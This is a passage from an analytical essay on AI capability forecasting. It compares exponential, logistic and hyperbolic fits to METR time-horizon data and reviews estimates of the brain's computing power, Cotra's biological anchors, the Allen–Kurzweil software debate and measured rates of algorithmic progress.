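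At the efficiency limit, 20 watts would allow about 10¹⁷ four-bit operations a second, or about 6 × 10¹⁵ with 16-bit numbers. Both are within a factor of ten or so of Kurzweil's estimate for the brain. His higher estimate of 10¹⁹, for simulating every neuron in detail, would take about two kilowatts even with four-bit numbers. AI can also use far more power than a brain, since data centres already draw hundreds of megawatts. Unless the brain needs far more computation than Kurzweil thinks, the physical limits of hardware do not prevent human-level AI.

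Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations a second by 2045. At the estimated limit of present chip technology, a machine that fast would draw about 21 gigawatts, the output of roughly twenty large nuclear reactors. Even if each calculation erased only one bit, at Landauer's minimum energy, the machine would draw 290 kilowatts, and its electricity would cost $1,000 every day or two. Reaching his 2045 target therefore requires reversible computing or something equally new, but reaching human-level AI probably doesn't.

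Modis's own ceiling for computing is also far above the human level. He expects computing power to stop at least 25 orders of magnitude short of Kurzweil's ultimate limit of 10⁵⁰ calculations a second, mostly because people will no longer want more. That would still allow up to 10²⁵ calculations a second, equal to a billion human brains on Kurzweil's estimate. Modis doubts that so much computing power would produce dangerous machines, but his reasons don't depend on S-curves. He thinks that intelligence brings little power by itself and that machines would need bodies to study us.

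A low ceiling would therefore have to come from something other than hardware. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes several candidates, of which the most important is knowledge. The author argues that once AI has absorbed everything people have written, it can learn more only through experiments, which are slow and getting harder. The author therefore expects progress to level off at about the ability of a very intelligent person who remembers all of human knowledge. A commenter agrees that the curve will be S-shaped but expects it to level off far above human ability, because human neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second and the birth canal limits the size of the brain.

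The point about experiments is a good one for fields such as drug development, where a trial takes years however clever its designer is. It is weaker in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check a proof or run a program within seconds. There, AI can generate and test new material without waiting for real-world experiments. The author concedes that computers surpassed people at chess and Go in this way. Besides, nobody has ever remembered all of human knowledge, so a machine at the author's proposed ceiling would already be superhuman.

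## Which curve fits the progress of AI since 2019

Hardware can keep improving after AI has stalled, so records of AI ability would show a ceiling more directly. The best-known record comes from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models. It starts with GPT-2 in 2019 and shows exponential growth, which has sped up since 2023. Others have fitted an S-curve and a hyperbola to the same data, and METR has since tested enough new models to check the S-curve's forecast.

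### How METR measures ability

METR measures a model's "time horizon": the length, in human working time, of the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled programmers and machine-learning engineers do each task against the clock, and the geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length, t. An AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate, p:

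p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β.

The chance of success is 50% when t equals h, so h is the time horizon. The slope β measures how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. This is also a logistic curve, but it relates success to task length for a single model, and fitting it requires no assumption about growth over the years.

A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task, and the model usually finishes much faster. The model doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers.

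METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the trend.

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR could not retest the three earliest models, so the first row uses their old results in both columns. Doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 a year, and doubling every 131 days multiplies it by 6.9.

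The shrinking doubling times could mean that growth is double exponential, as Kurzweil believes it is in computing, or that exponential growth switched once to a faster rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures of ability, fitting each curve to early data and scoring how well it predicted the results of later models. Three measures, including METR's, showed clear acceleration. Two separate trends described it best, one for ordinary models and a steeper one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on one type of curve. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

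The trend seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Individual horizons were much less certain, because a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. One bias that could affect the doubling time remains untested. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks are longer than their recorded times indicate, and AI has improved faster than the chart shows.

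### An S-curve with its bend in June 2025

METR sees no sign of slowing and therefore rejects a logistic trend. But in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) found that a logistic curve, or sigmoid, fitted better than METR's exponential for the 15 models that had led METR's chart, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. The sigmoid's inflection point was 6 June 2025, already eight months in the past. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for the exponential, or typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

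This comparison is much weaker than it looks. METR fitted its exponential to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for an old model and a new one. Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid to minimise errors in minutes, then scored both curves in minutes. The sigmoid also has three adjustable parameters, one more than the exponential, and the test used the same data as the fit. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

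When errors are measured in minutes, the old models barely affect the fit. GPT-2's horizon was between half a second and three seconds. A curve that gave it 30 seconds would be wrong by a factor of ten or more, but would add less than 0.02 to the mean squared error. A 10% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes would add 20. The sigmoid therefore fits 2025 well and the earlier years very badly. It has to be very steep to match the 2025 horizons and bend in June, so it gives GPT-4 a horizon of well under a minute, when METR measured about five, and GPT-2 less than a thousandth of a second.

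Ge and colleagues also offer a theory of why growth might look exponential and then stop. They treat ability as a product of several technologies, each of which follows its own sigmoid. Let σ(x) = 1/[1 + exp(−x)], and suppose that k technologies reach their inflection points at equal intervals α, where α is at least 2:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα).

They prove that f grows like exp(kx) up to time 0, before any technology bends. Between the first bend and the last it is roughly

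f(x) ≈ exp[−(α/2)(k − x/α)²],

and after the last bend it stays between 1/4 and 1. Like the sum of successive S-curves in the last section, the product looks exponential until the final technology bends.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't describe METR's data well. In the middle period the growth rate is k − x/α, which falls steadily. With three technologies, it drops from 3 to about 2 after the first bend and to about 1 after the second. The doubling time therefore gets longer, whereas METR's has become shorter.

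The model that Ge and colleagues actually fitted avoids this problem:

h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning).

Here "base" is the ability of a model without reasoning, "reasoning" is the quality of its reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. The second factor stays at 1 until reasoning models appear and then speeds up growth. In the fit, base ability reaches its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning reaches its inflection point on 6 June 2026.

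### The forecasts against later models

A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. On METR's old tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, and Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July. A logistic curve with its inflection point between those two models has a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes.

The new tasks complicate the test, because METR's estimates for some models rose when it switched to them. GPT-5's estimate rose the most, by 55%. Raising the sigmoid's ceiling by the same 55% gives 5.4 hours. This adjustment favors the sigmoid, because the other models' estimates rose less.

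| Model | Time horizon | 95% interval | Compared with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, old tasks | 4.8 hours | 1.8–21 hours | 1.4 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5, new tasks | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours | 1.0 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6, new tasks | 12 hours | | 2.2 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview, new tasks | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours | at least 3 times |

METR published the first of these figures in December 2025, before Ge and colleagues released their paper, but the figure's interval was too wide to prove anything. The result for Claude Mythos settles the question, because even the bottom of its interval is well above the raised ceiling. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version in March 2026, and METR added the result to its chart on 8 May.

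The sigmoid still doesn't fit after allowing for possible errors in METR's method. In a research note, METR found that other reasonable ways of fitting the success curve would lower recent horizons by up to 35%, and that correcting for noise in the human times might lower them by about another 30%. Applying both reductions to Mythos's horizon would leave more than seven hours.

The exponentials did better. GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes on the new tasks in August 2025. From there, the horizon would reach about 8 hours by mid-March 2026 if it doubled every 196 days, about 11 hours if it doubled every 131 days, and about 20 hours if it doubled every 89 days. The last two values are inside the interval for Mythos, and the first is just below it. GPT-5's own horizon is uncertain by about a factor of two, so this comparison can't show which of the three rates is right.

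The Mythos result did not rule out the model with separate base and reasoning abilities, because that model follows METR's exponential until about July 2026 and predicts a plateau only afterward. In this model, reasoning was at half its ceiling on 6 June 2026 and base ability was at more than half, so the horizon could never reach four times its level on that date. A horizon that doubled every 131 days would pass that limit in late February 2027.

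The first evidence on that forecast is unfavourable. In November 2026 METR published new measurements that included much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Five months is too short to rule out a gradual bend, but the title of the version for the 2026 ICML conference, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, already looks too confident.

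### Counting systems and papers

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, also conclude that AI is near its inflection point, using data that go back to 1950. They counted the notable AI systems built up to each year and fitted a sum of logistic curves:

L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ/[1 + exp(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ)].

Each curve stands for one wave of AI research, with a ceiling aᵢ, a midpoint mᵢ and a width wᵢ. The current wave, deep learning, has its midpoint in mid-2024 and a ceiling of about 1,665 systems. A single logistic curve fitted to the number of AI papers on a preprint server has its midpoint in late 2024. Jin and colleagues expect the wave to fade between 2035 and 2040 unless a theoretical breakthrough starts a new one, and conclude that the singularity is not coming soon.

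Both sets of data end in 2023, before the midpoints, and such early fits tend to put the ceiling too low. Jin and colleagues date the decline by a convention that ends a wave two standard deviations after its midpoint, when the curve has reached 97% of its ceiling. The sum of curves fits the counts of systems almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.9996, but a close fit is easier to get with ten adjustable parameters and a running total, which is always smooth.

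More fundamentally, these counts don't measure ability. GPT-2 and Claude Mythos would each add one to the total, though Claude Mythos's horizon is at least 19,000 times as long. The number of new systems could even fall because AI was improving, if one general model replaced dozens of specialised ones or only a few companies could afford to train a leading model. Paper counts measure how many people are working on AI and how much they publish. That effort might affect future progress, but publishing could peak long before or after AI's abilities do.

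### A hyperbola and its correction

*Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*, a forum post written after METR had tested GPT-5, claimed that a hyperbola fitted METR's time horizons much better than an exponential did. The author made the same kind of comparison as Ge and colleagues, fitting the hyperbola to the horizons themselves and the exponential to their logarithms, then scoring both on the horizons.

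Another forum user repeated the exercise, fitting both curves to the horizons, and the exponential's error was about half the hyperbola's. The exponential also fitted better when both curves were fitted to the logarithms of the horizons. The post's author added a note conceding a "big error". A double exponential and a sigmoid fitted the same data about as well as the exponential, although the three curves predict very different futures.

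A later post, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, got a hyperbola by changing the measure. METR asks how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls to 50%. But people also fail more often at longer tasks, so the post asks instead how long a task can be before the model becomes less reliable than METR's human testers. Let h and β be the horizon and slope for the model, and H and B the same quantities for people. The two success curves cross at a task length t given by

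ln t = (β ln h − B ln H)/(β − B).

People's success rate falls more slowly than a model's as tasks get longer, so B is smaller than β. As models improve, β approaches B and the denominator approaches zero. If the model is already better than people at short tasks, t then goes to infinity. Human-relative horizons doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

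The post compares the curves using Akaike weights, which divide 100% of the support between rival models after a penalty for extra parameters. The hyperbola gets 99% on the human-relative measure but 45% on METR's measure. These weights depend heavily on which models the author includes. The fitted hyperbola reaches infinity on 2 September 2026, but according to an addendum, Claude Opus 4.5 had effectively matched the human slope by the end of 2025.

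An infinite horizon on this measure means only that the model's fitted curve no longer falls below that of METR's testers. Those testers had little incentive to finish long tasks, and their curve implies only a 22% chance of success at a 16-hour task. Matching them is a real achievement, but a model can do so and still be far from having unlimited ability.

### How the scale changes the curve

If the shape of growth can change with the measure, we also need to know whether equal steps on METR's scale are equal steps in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced that assumption with a flexible function f, estimated from the data:

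ln[p/(1 − p)] = a − β · f(log t),

where a is the model's ability. The function turned out to be nearly straight overall but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For AI, a half-hour task is hardly more difficult than a two-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both steps are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart. Their curve also predicted results on tasks it had not seen better than METR's did.

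They don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. Their estimates of ability, once rescaled, match METR's chart with an R² of 0.996, which is closer than their corrected horizons match it. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability than of task length. But the rescaling includes taking an exponential, and without that step the ability scores rise roughly in a straight line.

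METR's formula shows how the same progress can produce curves of several shapes. Suppose that a model's horizon starts at 4 minutes and doubles every four months, and that the slope β is 1.

| Year | Time horizon | Doublings so far | Success at one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 minutes | 0 | 6% |
| 1 | 32 minutes | 3 | 35% |
| 2 | 4.3 hours | 6 | 81% |
| 3 | 34 hours | 9 | 97% |

The horizon grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, and the success rate follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. The success rate levels off in the third year only because the model still fails few of the one-hour tasks. A chart of the last column would therefore seem to show AI levelling off, even though the horizon is still growing exponentially.

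Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, finds the same ambiguity in chess. Chess programs' Elo ratings, which are calculated from game results, have risen roughly linearly. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so a program that gains 400 points every few years multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by ten each time. Its progress is linear in rating but exponential in odds, and Ord sees no agreed reason to prefer either scale.

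In Ord's other example, a system fails at 10% of its tasks and the failure rate falls by one percentage point a month. Its reliability rises in a straight line from 90% to 100%. The average number of tasks per failure is 10 at the start, 20 after five months and 100 after nine, and becomes infinite after ten. This is the hyperbola C/(T − t), although the system has only improved steadily to a perfect score. Ord borrows a term from physics and calls this a "coordinate singularity", meaning one that exists only because of the choice of measure.

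Ord thinks METR's horizon behaves somewhat like the number of tasks per failure. A model with an infinite horizon would never fail at the kinds of task METR sets, but it might still learn slowly from experience or lack originality. METR's November update found such a gap, with models weaker at work that needs judgment than at coding. When models designed new tests of AI for METR, its staff judged none of the tests useful. METR has also found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, although horizons in other fields have grown at similar rates.

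METR is also running out of tasks long enough to measure the best models. None of its 228 tasks is longer than 30 hours, and only 31 take eight hours or more. METR has human times for just five of those 31 and relies on estimates for the rest. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to about 7 if METR leaves out the tasks it has made public, mainly because the model did so well on a handful of research problems. METR considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable. Longer tasks would help, but Nguyen and Fithian warn that the function f could turn flat or steep beyond 30 hours, in which case a further tenfold rise in the horizon might represent a very small or very large gain in ability.

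Choosing another scale can change which curve looks natural to extend, and therefore the date someone predicts for work no model has yet done, but it doesn't affect when a model first completes a particular piece of work.

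## The hardware and software that human-level AI requires

Kurzweil expected machines to match the brain's speed first and to acquire the software about ten years later. Estimates of the required speed range from 10¹³ to 10⁴³ calculations a second, mostly because researchers disagree about how much biological detail a machine must reproduce. The most plausible estimates are near the bottom of that range, and a single AI chip now reaches some of them. Software has been harder to get, and developers have obtained it by using far more computation to train AI systems than to run them.

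### Counting the brain's calculations

Moravec and Kurzweil both estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from parts that engineers had already imitated. Moravec scaled by weight, from a billion instructions per second for part of the retina to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. For his cerebellum-based estimate, Kurzweil scaled by number of neurons. A simulation of 10⁴ neurons took 10⁸ calculations per second, or 10⁴ per neuron, and he put the whole brain at about 10¹¹ neurons, which gives 10¹⁵ calculations per second.

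Scaling the same simulation by weight instead of by number of neurons would give an answer about eight times higher, because the cerebellum has about 80% of the brain's neurons but only a tenth of its weight. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the foundation Open Philanthropy, relies less on estimates of this kind. The retina differs from the rest of the brain, and some recent neural-network models of retinal neurons suggest that Moravec's figure is too low even for the retina.

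Carlsmith relies more on counting signals. Neurons communicate by electrical spikes that cross connections called synapses, so

FLOP per second = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike.

The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives roughly 0.1 to 2 spikes a second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each spike, it needs between 10¹³ and 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second in total. Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts, finds a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible.

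Kurzweil's higher count, 10¹⁹, uses the same formula with different inputs. He assumes 10¹⁴ connections and a reset time of five milliseconds, which allows each connection to carry up to 200 signals a second, or about 10¹⁶ signals a second in total. He counts 1,000 calculations per signal to account for the complex chemistry and geometry of a real neuron. But 200 times a second is the fastest a neuron could fire with that reset time, and most neurons are quiet most of the time. At one spike a second, his count falls to 10¹⁷, the top of Carlsmith's range.

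The brain's energy use limits how much computation it can do. As calculated earlier, 20 watts is enough for at most about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second at Landauer's minimum energy per erasure. If each useful FLOP in the brain erases at least one bit, the brain can perform no more than about 7 × 10²¹ useful FLOP per second. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, but he puts the chance that a machine needs more than 10²¹ FLOP per second below 10%. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough, given the right software.

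All these methods estimate how much computation would be enough. A machine that reproduces every spike would presumably do what the brain does, but a better-designed machine might do the same work with far less computation. Carlsmith notes that it is generally easier to show that an amount of computation is sufficient than that it is necessary.

### Copying the brain's mechanism

The figures are much higher for whole-brain emulation, which means building a computer model that works by the same internal processes as a particular brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish this from simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if someone asked it about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would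 probably make one up.

Their definition comes from a 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom, who estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain at different levels of detail. The table lists some of those estimates alongside the others.

| What the computer reproduces | Calculations per second |
|---|---|
| Functions of the retina, scaled up (Moravec) | 10¹⁴ |
| Functions of brain regions, with a safety margin (Kurzweil) | 10¹⁶ |
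| Signals between neurons (Carlsmith) | 10¹³–10¹⁷ |
| Spiking neurons (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10¹⁸ |
| Every connection, with detailed neurons (Kurzweil) | 10¹⁹ |
| Electrical activity within each neuron (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10²² |
| Metabolism as well (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10²⁵ |
| Individual molecules (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10⁴³ |

The last figure is about 10²¹ times the number of bits the brain has enough energy to erase each second, so it cannot measure how much useful computing the brain does. Simulating a physical object in detail nearly always takes far more calculation than the object itself performs. For example, simulating the molecules of a pocket calculator as it adds two numbers would require a supercomputer.

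Zanichelli and colleagues consider it an open question how much detail a faithful emulation needs. Glial cells, hormones and the chemicals that adjust whole groups of neurons might all matter. They find that, at the scale of a mammal's brain, memory and the speed of connections between chips limit emulation more than processing does. Carlsmith gives the example of Eugene Izhikevich, who simulated a brain-sized network and would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of its synapses. He didn't have that much memory, so his program recomputed the network's anatomy at every time step. One Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, but storing 10,000 terabytes would take about 125,000 of these chips.

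The lower figures are more relevant to human-level AI, because the machine does not need a particular person's memories. By Carlsmith's central estimate, the hardware to run such a system has existed for years. In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku ran at about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, several hundred times that estimate.

### Running a mind and training one

Kurzweil compared the brain with the computer that would run a finished program. Modern AI systems also have to learn, which takes much more computation. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that Carlsmith uses as an example, needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing about five million games against itself.

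The two requirements are connected, since training consists largely of running the system over and over and adjusting it. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used this connection to turn Carlsmith's figures into estimates for training. "TAI" is transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so it isn't quite the same as human-level AI. Her formula is

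training FLOP = F × H × KPᵃ.

F is the FLOP the model uses for each second of experience at a human pace. H is the "effective horizon", the number of seconds of experience it takes to find out whether the model has done better or worse. The last term is the number of such trials, which grows with P, the number of adjustable parameters in the network. K and a are constants estimated from past training runs.

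Cotra sets F at about 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the brain, because engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than nature's. A network that size would have around 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. H is much harder to pin down. A model that predicts the next word of a text gets feedback at once, while someone who starts a company might wait ten years. With a horizon of about nine hours, or 32,000 seconds, and 10¹⁴ trials, the formula gives

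10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

On the same hardware, that would pay for running one copy of the finished model for about a hundred billion years.

### Cotra's anchors

The horizon is so uncertain that Cotra uses several "anchors", each a different analogy for how much training a machine would need with 2020 methods.

| Anchor | Median training FLOP |
|---|---|
| Computation in one human lifetime, unadjusted | 10²⁴ |
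| Human lifetime, adjusted for less efficient machines | 10²⁷, later 10²⁸ |
| Neural network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³¹ |
| Neural network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ |
| Neural network, horizon of hours | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Neural network, horizon of about a year | 10³⁸ |
| Computation in all animal brains during evolution | 10⁴¹ |

The lifetime figure is the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second multiplied by a billion seconds (about 32 years), which gives 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplies this by a thousand, to 10²⁷, partly because AI learns much less efficiently than people do. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had already trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading. Babies may also inherit abilities from evolution, such as recognising faces. Cotra then raises the median again, to 10²⁸, because companies could already have afforded the cheaper training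 runs in the range and none had produced transformative AI.

For evolution, she assumes that animals with neurons have existed for 10¹⁶ seconds. About 10²¹ of them were alive at any one time, each performing about 10⁴ FLOP per second, roughly as many as a tiny worm. Larger animals add little to the total because there are relatively few of them. Astral Codex Ten's explanation of the method, *Biological Anchors*, lists the weights she assigned: 65% to the three ordinary neural-network anchors, 10% to evolution, 10% to the genome and 5% to the lifetime.

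The largest training runs, measured in plain FLOP, have passed only the lowest of these figures. In Epoch AI's data, Grok 3 became the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025, and Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶, used 500 times the computation of a human lifetime. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, gives a guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ for the largest model of 2026, probably Claude Mythos 5. If so, training runs have just passed the first adjusted lifetime figure of 10²⁷, but would still have to grow almost 8,000-fold to reach the shortest neural-network anchor.

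In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argued that METR's results rule out a horizon of seconds, since AI can already do tasks that take people seconds and still isn't human-level. This seems to confuse two kinds of horizon. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, while Cotra's horizon is how long a model runs in training before it gets feedback. A model that learns mostly by predicting the next word might still learn to do work that takes days. Cotra wrote in 2020 that some skills learned on short problems could carry over to longer ones. METR's figure of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview is some evidence that such skills do carry over, though developers now also train models on longer tasks.

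### The complexity brake

Having a large enough computer doesn't provide the software for human-level AI. Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and funded a brain research institute, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves raised this objection to Kurzweil in 2011. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015), they saw three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch. They thought all three were unlikely to succeed by 2045.

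Their main reason was what they called the "complexity brake". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their claim that understanding the brain's structure is "getting harder as we learn more", because closer study keeps revealing more variation among neurons. They also saw no exponential trend in brain science, which had progressed irregularly, through surprises such as the discovery that adult brains can rewire themselves. Duplicating a brain would face the same difficulty, since a scan shows where the parts are but not how each one behaves. They believed the complexity brake applied to AI research too.

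AI Impacts finds too little information in the article to judge the argument. Even if a field is progressing slowly and has far to go, we can't conclude that it will miss a particular date unless we can measure both its speed and the distance left. AI Impacts had found the same gap in Kurzweil's argument for the opposite conclusion.

Kurzweil replied within days. In *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), he complains that Allen seems not to have read his 2005 book, which he wrote partly to answer the charge that software was "stuck in the mud". He also cites a calculation by the mathematician Martin Grötschel about linear programming, a standard method for planning problems. Between 1988 and 2003, the time needed to solve a benchmark problem fell by a factor of about 43 million. Faster computers accounted for a factor of 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000.

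This is good evidence that software can improve as fast as hardware. However, researchers in linear programming already had working methods and only had to speed them up. In 2011 nobody had even a slow method for general intelligence, so there was no speedup to measure.

### What the genome shows

Kurzweil also answers that the brain must be simpler than it looks, because its design fits into the genome. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) reports his argument that the genome holds about 800 million bytes, or about 50 million once the repetition is compressed. Kurzweil assigns half of that to the brain, the equivalent of about a million lines of code. An earlier version, Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, gives 23 million bytes for the whole genome and a million times more for a description of the brain's connections. Kurzweil explains the difference by saying that the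 genome specifies processes that start out partly random and then organise themselves. If he is right, Allen and Greaves are wrong that every circuit needs its own explanation.

The biologist P. Z. Myers argues in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (Freethought Blogs, 2010) that the genome argument is bogus, and that Kurzweil never explains how anyone would do the reverse-engineering. Both men agree that nobody could work out the brain's design from the genome alone. A genome does nothing without a cell to read it, and the brain that results also depends on chemistry, the growing body and years of experience, so counting only the bytes in the genome leaves out part of what produces a brain.

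Genome size is also a poor guide to ability. Mice have about as much DNA as people do, and the Japanese canopy plant has fifty times as much.

Kurzweil's argument still shows that a fairly short set of rules, plus a suitable environment, must be enough to produce a mind, because evolution could not have stored a separate instruction for each of 10¹⁴ connections. But a short set of rules can be extremely hard to find. Cotra's genome anchor has only 750 million parameters, few by modern standards, but the search requires 3 × 10³³ FLOP because testing each small change means running a brain-sized model through years of experience. She doubts that researchers could do even this with current methods. A similar search using a mouse-sized brain and hour-long trials would have cost about $2 million in 2020, yet no one had produced a system that learned new skills as well as the argument implies.

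### The route that worked

Neither side predicted how developers would build capable AI. They built large neural networks with general-purpose designs, trained them to predict text, and then trained them further on tasks such as programming. Simplified ideas about neurons inspired neural networks decades ago, but developers didn't have to scan a brain or understand one in detail to build them. As Carlsmith puts it, training turns computation and data into software that people wouldn't otherwise know how to make.

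Allen and Greaves were largely right about brain science. Zanichelli and colleagues find that no method can yet record individual spikes from over 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The effective bandwidth of recordings has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, or one doubling every two and a half years, whereas Kurzweil had expected the resolution of brain scans to keep doubling every year. Researchers have mapped all the connections in an adult fruit fly's brain. Mapping costs have fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for a tiny worm to about $100 for a young zebrafish, but even at $100 per neuron, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Brain scans have not produced the working models of human intelligence that Kurzweil expected in the mid-2020s.

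But slow progress in brain science didn't hold AI back. Allen and Greaves had listed building AI from scratch as a possible route and dismissed it because the field didn't seem to be improving exponentially. A year later, the image-recognition network AlexNet won a major contest and started the deep-learning boom. The complexity brake slows people who have to understand a system before they can build it, and training removes much of that need. Researchers still understand little of how large language models work inside, yet the models have become more capable.

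Kurzweil was wrong about the method too, though his general expectation that software would catch up with hardware has held up much better than theirs. The genome argument has a rough parallel in modern AI. People can define and train a large language model with a few thousand lines of code, and training produces the parameters, which take up about 350 gigabytes in GPT-3. This parallel doesn't vindicate Kurzweil's forecast, because he expected people to find the short program by studying the brain.

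### How fast the software improves

Once training became the main source of software, researchers could measure its progress. They ask how much less computation it takes each year to reach the same level of ability. If that amount falls by a factor of r each year, a task that needs C₀ FLOP today will need

C(t) = C₀/rᵗ

after t years.

| Estimate | What it covers | Reduction per year | Time to halve |
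|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | 16 months |
| Ho and colleagues | training on text, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | overall ability of leading models | 6 times | 5 months |
| MIRI | cheapest model at each level, 2023–2025 | 16–60 times | 2–3 months |

Cotra based her forecast on the study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. She lowered its rate to about 1.3 times a year because she expected slower progress on a new and harder problem, and she said she had researched this part of her model least. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* identifies it as her largest error. Researchers had already made the simplest improvements in image recognition, a fairly easy problem, whereas harder tasks left more room for progress.

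Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets the figure of six by placing many tests on a single scale of ability, then separating the gains due to better software from those due to larger training runs. Its figure may be higher partly because Ho and colleagues looked at the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that a model's score at this stage doesn't reflect the ability it gains from improvements in reinforcement learning, the later stage that trains it to write code and solve scientific problems.

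The highest estimate is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which fits a line through the models that reached each level of ability with the least training computation. A commenter on its forum copy objects that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers probably used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could then match them with much less computation without any great advance.

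Matching an existing model's performance is also easier than reaching that performance first. A developer can train a small model on a larger one's answers, which is called distillation, and the small model's training cost doesn't include the cost of the larger one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the recent fall in the cost of running models to distillation. Nobody can distil the first human-level AI from an earlier one, so the rates of three and six seem more relevant to it than the rate of sixty.

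### Whether the gains depend on scale

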